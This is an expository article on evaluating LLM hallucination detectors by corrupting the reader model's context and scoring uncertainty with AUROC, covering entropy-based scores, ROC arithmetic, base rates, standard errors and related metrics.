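# Testing hallucination detectors by corrupting a language model's context and measuring uncertainty with AUROC

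## The test and the reasoning behind it

Large language models sometimes write fluent text that is false or unsupported by the document they are working from. Researchers call both failures hallucinations. A hallucination detector flags such text. Many detectors compute an uncertainty score from the model's probabilities, repeated samples of its answers, or its internal states, and treat a high score as a warning. A common way to test these detectors is to deliberately corrupt the model's input, for instance with an irrelevant or false passage, and check whether the score rises.

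The test usually involves answering questions from a text. The language model under test, called the reader model, receives a question and a context, such as a story or a retrieved passage, and writes an answer. Most of the questions come from public datasets. CoQA has questions about short stories and articles, and OpenBookQA has four-option science questions, each with a supporting fact. TriviaQA has trivia questions, which researchers pose either with a passage or closed-book, meaning without any context. A closed-book model must rely on its parametric memory, which is what it learned in training.

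### False, or unsupported

A factuality error is an answer that conflicts with the facts. A faithfulness error is an answer that the context does not support. The two often occur together, but not always. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) asked Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States was. Without context, it answered Joe Biden, which was out of date but had been correct when the model was trained. The researchers then put a false sentence before the question, stating that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, and the model named him as president. This answer is a factuality error but not a faithfulness error, because it repeats what the context states.

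Conversely, a model given an irrelevant passage may still answer correctly from parametric memory, producing a true statement that the passage doesn't support. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, allow for both cases by judging faithfulness against the supplied source and factuality against the state of the world at a given time. Whether an answer like "Joe Biden" is factual depends on the date.

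The meaning of "hallucination" has also changed. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reports that early work on language processing used the word for text unfaithful to a source. Later work extended it to any conflict with the facts, and the strictest definitions now cover only errors that a model states with unwarranted confidence. In the paper's audit of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The definition affects how a model is scored when it declines to answer. *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a service for testing the safety of language models, counts "I lack the information" as safe, and Kim and colleagues likewise distinguish expressed uncertainty from hallucination. But a scoring script that marks everything except the reference answer as wrong will count declining to answer as an error.

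### Uncertainty scores

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *aiXamine* describes the intuition behind most detectors: a flat distribution indicates that the model is uncertain, and an uncertain model is more prone to hallucinate. *Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies only mistakes that coincide with high uncertainty and leaves confident hallucinations out of scope.

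Let $p(y)$ be the probability of candidate $y$ at the point where the answer begins. Predictive entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y).$$

Entropy is zero when one candidate has all the probability and largest when every candidate is equally likely. The maximum-probability score is simpler, just one minus the probability of the top candidate, $1-\max_y p(y)$. Suppose the question is when the Vatican Library formally opened, and each year is a single candidate. If the model gives 0.8 to 1475 and 0.1 to each of two other years, the entropy is 0.64 (with natural logarithms) and the maximum-probability score is 0.2. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the scores rise to 1.09 and 0.6.

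Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, compute both scores at the first token of the answer, which takes a single pass through the model. Other researchers use the name predictive entropy for a quantity over whole answers. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer $r$ to obtain $P(r \mid x)$, where $x$ is the input, and then average over $B$ sampled answers:

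$$PE(x) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\ln P(r_b \mid x).$$

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which are generally below one, so a long answer looks improbable merely because it is long. The usual correction is to take the $N$th root of the product for an answer of $N$ tokens. Predictive entropy can be computed with or without this correction, so the term can refer to rather different quantities in different papers.

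Neither version can tell a change of wording from a change of content. Say the model answers the library question ten times and produces "1475" four times, "In 1475" three times and "It opened in 1475" three times. Over these three strings the entropy is again 1.09, although every answer gives the same year. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, deals with this problem. In the description by Li and colleagues, the method samples several answers, puts those with the same meaning into one group and takes the entropy over the sizes of the groups:

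$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c)\log P(c),$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of group $c$. The ten answers above form one group, so the semantic entropy is zero. Had the model answered 1475 four times, 1820 three times and 1954 three times, there would be three groups and a semantic entropy of 1.09.

Implementations differ in how they form and weight the groups. Manchingal and colleagues draw 16 answers per question and test two variants. In one, a separate model checks whether each of two answers entails the other. In the second, answers join a group when their numerical representations are similar enough. Both variants weight the groups by the probabilities of the answers in them rather than by the number of answers. Soudani and colleagues use a different formula, which averages $-\log P(c)$ with equal weight for every group. For two groups with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 and the equal-weight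 average is 1.20, whereas an even split gives 0.69 on both. The uneven split therefore ranks as more certain than the even one under entropy, but less certain under the equal-weight average.

Disagreement within an ensemble requires several models. Manchingal and colleagues train five LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights on top of one frozen model, and run every question through all five. If the members give the distributions $p_1,\dots,p_M$ and their average is $\bar p$, the mutual information is

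$$MI = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

Suppose there are two members and two possible answers. If both members give 0.5 to each answer, the average and each member have entropy 0.69, so the mutual information is zero. If one member gives 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, the average is the same, but each member has an entropy of only 0.33, and the mutual information is 0.37. The average alone doesn't show that the members disagree. The score that Manchingal and colleagues propose also uses each member's probabilities separately. It takes the lowest probability that any member assigns to each answer, then subtracts the largest of these from one. In the example, the score is 0.5 when both members split their probability evenly and 0.9 when they disagree.

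### Running the test

The experimenter starts with questions that a competent reader could answer from the context. The library question, for example, comes from CoQA, where it follows an article on the library. The experimenter then makes a corrupted copy of each case, though methods for doing this vary.

*Random-Set Large Language Models* (Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) keeps the CoQA story and replaces the question with a random one from the test set. For OpenBookQA, it replaces the answer options with random others. Manchingal and colleagues instead mostly keep the question and replace or alter the evidence, which is the passage in CoQA and TriviaQA and the supporting fact in OpenBookQA. Where there is no evidence to replace, as in closed-book TriviaQA, they replace the question and keep the answer side.

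Swapping the story or question typically produces an answer-free context, because an article about something else does not contain the library's date. A misleading context is a fluent, relevant passage that supports a wrong answer, such as the library article with 1475 changed to 1575. Zhou and colleagues produced misleading contexts by having GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the supporting passages with plausible but false content. Researchers do not always use separate labels for the two types. Manchingal's doctoral thesis, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), describes the question swap in CoQA as feeding the models "misleading contexts", although most of those stories would have no bearing on the new question.

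The reader model then answers every intact case and every corrupted one, and the experimenter computes the same uncertainty score for both and compares the two sets of scores. Mubashar and colleagues compared the means. For Llama2, a model from Meta, mean entropy rose from 0.39 with the correct context to 0.90 with the incorrect one on CoQA, and from 0.75 to 1.10 on OpenBookQA. They also modified Llama2 to output a range of probabilities for each token, and used the width of that range as the score. The mean width rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on CoQA and from 0.00 to 0.02 on OpenBookQA.

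They conclude that both models separate the two conditions well, but on CoQA the standard deviations of the entropy were 0.45 and 0.80 and the means differed by 0.51, so the two sets of scores must overlap a good deal. Manchingal and colleagues, with 250 intact and 250 corrupted prompts in each open-ended setting, instead report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted case scores higher than a randomly chosen intact one. *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* (2024) has a similar design and uses AUROC to measure how well a score picks out questions that a supporting paragraph cannot answer.

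### Labels for free

Much of the test's appeal is that its labels are easier to get. Testing a detector on a model's own mistakes requires deciding whether each answer is wrong, which is laborious for free text. Zhou and colleagues sampled 15 answers per question under each of three conditions (no context, correct context, misleading context) and had GPT-4.1 mini judge every one against the reference answer. The 3,000 questions in their misleading-context set required 135,000 judgments per reader model.

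Some rules take less work to apply, but they also involve judgement calls. Li and colleagues flag an answer as a hallucination when its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap in wording with the reference, is below 0.3. When Manchingal and colleagues score their models' actual errors, they accept a free-form answer that contains a reference answer, is contained in one, or shares enough words with one. Such rules can reject a correct paraphrase or accept a wrong answer that contains the right words.

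The corruption test needs no judge model or threshold to label its cases, because the experimenter swapped the stories and knows which cases have the wrong one. The experimenter can also make equal numbers of corrupted and intact cases, and can change the context while keeping the question fixed.

There is also reason to expect uncertainty to rise. Soudani and colleagues set out rules for how a sound uncertainty score should change when a question gains a context, assuming the context is accurate. If the answer stays the same, uncertainty should fall below its closed-book level when the context supports the answer, rise when the context contradicts it, and hardly change when the context is unrelated. A sound score will therefore be higher with an unrelated story than with the right one, even if the model answers "1475" both times, because the unrelated story gives no evidence for that answer.

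### From a higher score to a working detector

What the experiment establishes directly is modest: a score tends to be higher on corrupted inputs than on intact ones. Published claims go further, though not equally far. The abstract by Mubashar and colleagues credits their method with the capability to detect when a model is hallucinating. Manchingal and colleagues are more guarded. They call corrupted inputs "our proxy for the conditions under which a model hallucinates", and they report a separate AUROC for the model's own wrong answers. To get from "uncertainty rose when the context was corrupted" to "the score detects hallucinations", one needs four premises:

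1. Corrupted context makes the reader model hallucinate, and intact context does not.
2. "Corrupted" can therefore serve as the label for "hallucinated".
3. Uncertainty rises because the model is hallucinating.
4. A score that works in this test will work on hallucinations that arise in ordinary use.

The first premise is about what the model writes. For the library question, the model must give a false or unsupported year, not abstain, when it has the wrong story, and must answer correctly from the text when it has the right one. Whether the premise holds can depend on which sense of hallucination is meant. If the model answers "1475" from parametric memory despite the wrong story, the premise holds for faithfulness and fails for factuality. If it repeats "1575" from a doctored article, the reverse is true.

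The experimenter knows which stories were corrupted, and the second premise lets them label each answer by its story instead of checking the answer itself. Without that premise, the AUROC measures only how well the uncertainty score separates corrupted inputs from intact ones.

The third premise is that the hallucination causes the score to rise, rather than some other effect of replacing the story. The replacement also changes the story's topic, length, vocabulary and fit with the question.

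The fourth premise is that a score that ranks the artificial cases well, where the stories were swapped on purpose, will also rank cases from ordinary use well. In ordinary use, a search system may retrieve a passage that is nearly right, or a user may ask about something the model only partly learned in training.

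## What AUROC measures and what it leaves out

To use an uncertainty score as a detector, someone must set a threshold and flag every case that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold catches more of the corrupted cases but also flags more intact ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, summarizes this tradeoff across all possible thresholds in one number.

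Suppose four intact cases have scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and four corrupted cases have scores of 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2. Lowering the threshold step by step gives these counts:

| Threshold | Corrupted cases flagged | Intact cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.9 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.8 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.6 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.3 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
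| 0.1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Corrupted cases are the positives here, so the true-positive rate is the share of corrupted cases the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of intact cases it flags. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate (vertical) against the false-positive rate (horizontal), from the corner where the detector flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. Other studies count the model's wrong answers as the positives, but the arithmetic is the same.

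### Why the area is a probability

When the threshold falls past a corrupted score, the curve in this example moves up by a quarter. When it falls past an intact score, the curve moves right by a quarter and adds a vertical strip of area underneath. The strip's height is the share of corrupted cases already flagged, which are the ones that score higher than that intact case. The strips therefore add up to the share of all corrupted-intact pairs where the corrupted case scores higher. At 0.3 the threshold passes one case of each kind at once, so the curve moves diagonally and cuts the rectangle for that pair in half. This is why a tie counts as one half.

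With $n_+$ positive cases scoring $s^+_i$ and $n_-$ negative cases scoring $s^-_j$, the area is

$$A = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(\mathbf{1}[s^+_i > s^-_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s^+_i = s^-_j]\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. In the example, the corrupted score of 0.3 beats one intact score and ties with another, 0.6 and 0.8 beat three each, and 1.2 beats all four. That makes 11.5 of 16 pairs, an AUROC of 0.72.

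The double sum is the Mann-Whitney (or Wilcoxon) statistic, used to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists that this statistic is equivalent to the area under the ROC curve. In their example, a reader rated 109 CT images on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Counting pairs gave 0.893, as did measuring the area under the curve with its points joined by straight lines. The equivalence holds whatever the shape of the two distributions.

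AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or taking its logarithm leaves it unchanged. It is 1.0 even if the lowest corrupted case exceeds the highest intact one by only a thousandth. The group means alone do not determine the AUROC. If the CoQA entropies of Mubashar and colleagues were normally distributed in both conditions, the AUROC would be about 0.71, the normal cumulative probability at $0.51/\sqrt{0.45^2+0.80^2}$ (the difference in means divided by the combined standard deviation). This is only a rough guide, since entropy can't fall below zero and the real distributions must be skewed.

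An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank cases in the wrong order. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B on passages that contradict themselves, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.469 for detecting the model's bad answers. This is so close to 0.5 that the difference may be due to chance. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.531, but a researcher who chooses the direction after seeing the result needs fresh data to confirm it.

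A score can carry information and still have an AUROC of 0.5. If half the corrupted cases score below every intact case and the other half score above every intact case, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, even though two thresholds would separate the groups perfectly. This could happen in a test that mixes corruptions that lower the score with corruptions that raise it.

### Ties and scores of zero

Semantic entropy produces many ties, because it is zero whenever all the sampled answers have the same meaning, including when they are all wrong. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) gives the example of a model asked to divide a third by a half. The correct answer is two-thirds, but the model kept dividing 3 by 0.5 to get 6, so its semantic entropy was 0.0.

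In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked separately at questions on which all of a model's answers fell into one group. Semantic entropy gives all such questions the same score, so its AUROC on them was exactly 0.5. In some datasets, nearly half of these unanimous answers were wrong. The researchers' proposed score uses the model's logits, which are its raw outputs before conversion to probabilities, and had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67 on the same questions.

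Such cases are more common in some tasks than in others. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports results on seven benchmarks, normally with ten sampled answers per question. Among questions that produced hallucinations, the share with only one group of answers ranged from 39% for ambiguous trivia to 99% for summaries of financial texts. On the summaries, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A variant that measures how similar the answers are, without sorting them into groups, reached 0.75. But the same variant reached only 0.47 with GPT-4.1-mini, so measuring degrees of similarity does not always help.

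Ties at zero also make it hard to choose a threshold. Suppose semantic entropy is zero for 60% of hallucinated answers and 90% of correct ones. A threshold just above zero catches 40% of the hallucinations and flags 10% of the correct answers. The next lower threshold is zero, which flags everything. To catch 80% of the hallucinations, an operator would have to flag two-thirds of the zero-scoring answers at random, bringing the share of correct answers flagged to 70%. The AUROC is still between 0.65 and 0.67, because counting ties as one half amounts to drawing a straight line across the gap in the ROC curve, through points that no threshold can reach.

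Drawing more samples makes the scale finer, but only gradually. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) describes a test with 15 answers per question and base-10 logarithms, which gives a maximum entropy of 1.18. The smallest value above zero is 0.11, about a tenth of the maximum, and it occurs when 14 answers agree and one differs.

### Pooled and paired comparisons

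In a corruption test, the same question often appears with both its intact context and a corrupted one. AUROC doesn't use this pairing. With 250 questions there are 62,500 corrupted-intact pairs, and only 250 of them compare a question with itself. The rest compare the corrupted version of one question with the intact version of another, which may be much easier or harder.

Ten questions could have intact scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and so on up to 2.0, with corruption raising each score by 0.05. Because this rise is smaller than the gaps between questions, each corrupted case scores higher than only its own intact version and those of the questions below it. The corrupted case therefore scores higher in $1+2+\dots+10=55$ of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.55. A reader who saw only that figure could miss that corruption has a small but completely consistent effect on the score.

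To find out whether uncertainty rises for each question, one has to subtract the intact score from the corrupted score question by question. The simplest summary is the share of questions that rise, here 100%. The mean difference adds the size of the effect. If the differences $d_1,\dots,d_n$ have mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s_d$, a 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}},$$

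where $t$ is about 2 for large samples and 2.26 for ten questions. If the ten rises were not identical but ran from 0.01 to 0.09, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.026, the interval would be 0.03 to 0.07. Treating the intact and corrupted scores as unrelated groups would give an interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.6, because the differences between questions swamp the effect.

The two paired summaries can disagree with each other and with the AUROC. Suppose three questions have intact scores of 1, 2 and 3 and corrupted scores of 10, 1.9 and 2.9. The large jump on the first question raises the AUROC to 0.67 and the mean difference to almost 3, even though the score fell on the other two questions.

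The right comparison depends on the claim. A deployed detector usually applies one threshold to all questions and can't compare a corrupted input with its intact version, so the pooled AUROC better reflects how it is used. The third premise relies on the claim that corruption *causes* uncertainty to rise, and testing that claim requires the paired differences. If the experimenter keeps the story and swaps the question, as Mubashar and colleagues did for CoQA, the natural pairs share a story rather than a question, so differences between questions remain in the comparison.

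Pooling datasets raises a similar difficulty. Hajji and colleagues combined all their benchmarks before computing AUROC, so that small datasets would not count as much as large ones. On the combined data, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.469 on self-contradictory passages alone. Many pairs in the combined data come from different datasets, and a score can rank these correctly just by being higher on the harder dataset. The researchers saw this with an attention-based score for Mistral-7B, which was visibly higher on unanswerable questions when they compared datasets, but the signal was less distinct within the dataset that contained those questions.

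Groups within a single dataset can have the same effect. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, used the number of tokens in an answer as a baseline detector. For Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which human annotators marked unsupported passages, this baseline reached an AUROC of 0.75 and beat every uncertainty score tested. Longer answers contained more hallucinations. When they divided the answers into five groups by length, the baseline's mean AUROC within the groups was only 0.54 to 0.57. Some of that drop is inevitable because lengths vary less within a group, but it does show that the 0.75 came mostly from length differences between groups.

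### Base rates

Test sets often contain equal numbers of positive and negative cases. Li and colleagues, for example, kept 2,500 hallucinated and 2,500 correct answers from TriviaQA. Hallucinations may be much rarer in ordinary use, but AUROC would not reflect this, because the true-positive rate is calculated only from the positives and the false-positive rate only from the negatives. According to the manual for MedCalc, a statistics program, the ROC curve does not depend on how common a disease is, but the predictive value of a test result depends heavily on it.

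The predictive value of a flag is its precision, meaning the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinations. If a share $\pi$ of all answers is hallucinated,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Consider a threshold that catches 80% of hallucinations and flags 20% of correct answers. In a half-and-half test, its precision is 80%. Now suppose that 3% of answers are hallucinated. Out of 1,000 answers, 30 are hallucinations, and the detector flags 24 of them. It also flags 194 of the 970 correct answers. Only 24 of the 218 flags are right, a precision of 11%.

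If 3% of answers are hallucinated, the detector can flag only 2.5% of correct answers if it is to reach 50% precision while still catching 80% of hallucinations. Its performance at such low false-positive rates depends on the far left of the ROC curve, which makes up very little of the area, so two detectors with the same AUROC can differ greatly there. Suppose one detector's curve rises in a straight line to a true-positive rate of 50% at a false-positive rate of 2%, while another's rises in a straight line to 98% at a false-positive rate of 50%. Both curves then run straight to the top right corner, and both have an AUROC of 0.74. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the first detector catches 50% of hallucinations with 44% precision, and the second catches 4% with 6% precision.

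Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY therefore also report how many hallucinations each method catches at false-positive rates between 1% and 15%. False alarms take up human reviewers' time, and these limits correspond to how much reviewing an institution can manage. Hanley and McNeil likewise treated the real mix of cases and the relative seriousness of the two kinds of error as separate from the discrimination that AUROC measures.

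A threshold chosen on balanced data may also be wrong for real data. Li and colleagues set theirs on 100 labelled examples by maximising F1, a combination of precision and the share of positives caught. Because precision depends on the base rate, the threshold that maximises F1 does too. The AUROC stays the same at a new base rate only if the scores within each class keep the same distribution. If the hallucinations in ordinary use are subtler than those in the test, the ROC curve changes.

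### Sampling error

A finite test gives only an estimate of the AUROC. The pairs share cases, so 62,500 pairs do not count as 62,500 independent observations. Hanley and McNeil give the standard error as

$$SE(A)=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_+-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_+n_-}}.$$

Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random positives both score higher than one random negative, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random positive scores higher than two random negatives. Both can be estimated from the data or with the approximations $Q_1=A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2=2A^2/(1+A)$, which Hanley and McNeil found slightly conservative when $A$ is 0.8 or more.

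With 250 cases in each class and an AUROC of 0.75, $Q_1$ is 0.600, $Q_2$ is 0.643 and the standard error is about 0.022. The 95% interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.79. Halving its width would take about four times as many cases.

The confidence interval widens quickly in small tests. Pawar and colleagues used one benchmark of multi-part questions about regulatory filings that has only 30 labelled examples. Even if half the answers were hallucinated, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a standard error of 0.09. With GPT-5.4, the 13 methods they compared on this benchmark had AUROCs from 0.435 to 0.725, and little of their ranking is likely to be reliable. With Llama 3.3 70B, every labelled answer was a hallucination, so there were no non-hallucinated answers to compare them with and the AUROC was undefined.

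The bootstrap estimates the standard error of an AUROC without a formula. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the test cases with replacement and recomputes the AUROC, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the results approximates the standard error. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, obtained spreads of 0.016 to 0.019 with 1,000 prompts.

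In a corruption test, the bootstrap should resample whole questions, keeping the intact and corrupted versions of each together. The Hanley-McNeil formula assumes the two groups of scores are independent, but a hard question may raise the uncertainty scores of both its versions, in which case the formula usually overstates the AUROC's standard error. Neither method measures how much the result depends on the particular set of random swaps, so a careful experimenter would also repeat the swapping.

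### Comparing two scores on the same prompts

Suppose two uncertainty scores have AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.79 on the same 250 questions, each with a standard error of 0.022. The intervals overlap, but this doesn't settle whether the scores differ. If a particular sample of questions happens to be easy, both AUROCs will probably be too high, and the error partly cancels in the difference. With a correlation $r$ between the two estimates,

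$$SE(A_1-A_2)=\sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2-2r\,SE_1\,SE_2}.$$

If $r$ is zero, the standard error of the difference is 0.031, and the 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.10. If $r$ is 0.8, the standard error is 0.014 and the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.07, which excludes zero.

Hanley and McNeil warned in 1982 that their sample-size table was unsuitable for comparing two methods tested on the same cases. By that table, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90 requires a separate set of 176 positives and 176 negatives for each method. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) added a correction for shared cases but assumed bell-shaped distributions. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson removed that assumption in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (1988). For each case,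 their test calculates the share of cases in the opposite class that each method's scores rank correctly against it. It then uses the variances and covariances of those shares to calculate the standard error of the difference between the AUROCs.

A paired bootstrap is an alternative to the standard DeLong test for comparing the AUROCs of two scores. Agnimo and colleagues drew 1,000 resamples, used the same resampled cases for both scores each time, and took the middle 95% of the differences in AUROC. The DeLong test allows for correlation between the two scores but treats the positive and negative cases as independent samples. In a corruption test where every question supplies one of each, resampling whole questions preserves both the correlation between scores and the dependence between the paired cases.

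### Companion measures

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) depends on the base rate. The curve plots precision against recall, which is another name for the true-positive rate. In the eight-case example, precision is 1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/7 as the threshold reaches each successive corrupted case, and the average of these values, 0.75, is a common estimate of the area. An uninformative score has an AUPRC equal to the share of positives, which is 0.5 here. An AUPRC is hard to interpret without that baseline. On one set of unanimous answers, Ma and colleagues found an AUPRC of 0.859 for semantic entropy, although every score was zero and the AUROC was 0.5.

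AUPRC gives more weight than AUROC to the cases with the highest scores, so the two can favour different methods. Phillips and colleagues trained a small model to predict how varied a language model's answers would be, and compared it with directly measuring the variation in 32 sampled answers. On TriviaQA, the small model had the higher AUROC for four of seven language models but the higher AUPRC for all seven. The researchers suggest that part of the reason is that direct measurement assigns zero uncertainty to an answer the language model repeats consistently, even when it is wrong.

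Other measures describe what happens when a system withholds its most uncertain answers. They require answers graded as right or wrong, so the labels "corrupted" and "intact" are not enough. A *risk-coverage curve* plots the error rate among the answers kept (risk) against the share kept (coverage). Suppose four answers, from least to most uncertain, are right, right, wrong and right. Keeping the first one, two, three or four gives risks of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4. An operator can use the curve to find what share of answers the system can give at a chosen error rate. The radiology study on discrete semantic entropy examined two points on such a curve by discarding questions with entropy above a half or a quarter of the maximum and recomputing accuracy on the rest.

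The rejection-accuracy curve shows the same information in terms of accuracy. The area under it, AURAC, is roughly the mean accuracy over all rejection rates, here $(1+1+2/3+3/4)/4=0.85$. An uninformative score would give an AURAC equal to the model's overall accuracy, here 0.75, so AURAC depends on the quality of both the detector and the model. Hajji and colleagues tested an attention-based score called RAUQ on several models. Its AUROC was nearly the same for Mistral-7B (0.80) and Mistral-Nemo (0.79), but its AURAC was 0.74 for Mistral-7B and 0.83 for Mistral-Nemo, probably because Mistral-Nemo gave better answers.

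The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) removes much of that dependence by comparing the score with random rejection and with an oracle that rejects the worst answers first:

$$PRR=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{score}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{oracle}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}.$$

A PRR of zero means the detector does no better than random rejection, and a PRR of one means it does as well as the oracle. Researchers use different curves to calculate it. Agnimo and colleagues average the quality of the answers that remain. For the four answers above, the three areas are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.94, which gives a PRR of 0.56. Hajji and colleagues describe replacing each rejected answer with a correct one and averaging over the full set, which gives a PRR of 0.33 for the same answers.

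When answers are marked only right or wrong, the replacement version of the PRR equals twice the AUROC minus one, so it adds no information. It becomes useful when answers receive graded marks, as in both studies, but even then it can stay close to the value given by that formula. For RAUQ on the self-contradictory passages, Hajji and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.709, which would imply a PRR of 0.418, and they measured a PRR of 0.412.

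Calibration error concerns the size of the scores, which AUROC disregards. If a model gives its answers a probability of 0.8, about 80% of them should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $n$ answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$ECE=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. A model that assigns 0.8 to every answer and gets 80% right has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Conversely, halving every stated probability ruins calibration and leaves the AUROC untouched.

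Entropy is not a probability of error, so this measure applies only after a researcher fits a conversion on labelled data. Agnimo and colleagues instead use rank-calibration error, which checks whether the expected quality of answers falls consistently as uncertainty rises. This lets them compare scores on different scales, but it doesn't convert an entropy of 1.09 into a probability that the answer is wrong.

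## Context that does not contain the answer

An experimenter can withhold the answer from the reader model's context in several ways, which create very different tasks. The model can still answer correctly from memory in some versions of the test, while in others the only correct response is to abstain.

### Four constructions

Most of the examples below use the library article and question from CoQA.

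| Construction | Example | Does a correct answer still exist? | Could the model give it from parametric memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage | The library question with a story about a lonely old lady and her bicycle | Yes, 1475 | Yes, if it learned the date in training |
| Swapped question | The library article with "Who were they waiting for?", which belongs to a story about a blizzard | Only in the missing story | Hardly ever |
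| Related passage without the answer (a hard negative) | The library question with an article on the library's manuscripts that gives no opening date | Yes, 1475 | Yes, if it learned the date in training |
| Unanswerable question | A story about fish who find a note in a bottle, with "Were they excited?", which the story leaves open | No | No |

A passage drawn at random may be relevant to the question. To make this unlikely, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, paired each TriviaQA question with the passage from another question and chose pairs with low textual similarity.

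After a question swap, a model can still answer some questions correctly. Many CoQA questions, such as "Who was the princess?", make no sense without their story. But the test-set examples that Mubashar and colleagues print also include "When was the Six-Day War fought?", which a model can answer from memory, and "Did Jenny help her mom pack?", which it has a fair chance of guessing correctly.

A hard negative is the closest of the four to an ordinary search failure, because search systems tend to return something on the right topic. It may also contain plausible wrong answers. The article on the manuscripts might mention the years of several catalogues, while the story about the old lady may contain no year. A model could answer with one of those years and show little uncertainty, so a detector with a high AUROC on random passages may not do as well on hard negatives.

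Unanswerable questions usually come from datasets built for the purpose. SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, includes questions that the accompanying paragraph appears to answer but doesn't. Some unanswerable questions have no true answer, such as whether the fish in an invented story were excited when the story doesn't say. But if a question asks for the name of a library's first librarian and the paragraph omits it, a true answer still exists. A model that gives the correct name from memory is counted as wrong because the dataset labels the question unanswerable.

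### The Random-Set LLM test

Mubashar and colleagues devised their corruption test for a new type of model, the random-set large language model. An ordinary model divides a total probability of one among individual tokens. A random-set model can also assign part of that total, called mass, to a set of tokens without dividing it among the set's members.

One example is the sentence "Joe likes to play ___", with a choice of "baseball" or "basketball". If an ordinary model gives each word a probability of 0.5, it is unclear whether both words are good completions or the model lacks the information to choose. A random-set model can distinguish the two cases by putting 0.5 on each word separately if both fit equally well, or all its mass on the pair if it can narrow the answer to these two words but can't choose between them.

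Mass on the pair could belong to either word, so each word's probability has a lower and an upper bound:

$$\underline P(t)=m(\{t\}),\qquad \overline P(t)=\sum_{A\ni t} m(A),$$

where $m(A)$ is the mass on set $A$ and the sum covers every set that contains token $t$. The *credal width* is the gap between these bounds for the token the model ranks highest. With all the mass on the pair, the probability of "baseball" could be anything from 0 to 1, so the width is 1. With 0.5 on each word, both bounds are 0.5 and the width is 0. An intermediate case would be 0.5 on "baseball", 0.1 on "basketball" and 0.4 on the pair. The probability of "baseball" then lies between 0.5 and 0.9, a width of 0.4.

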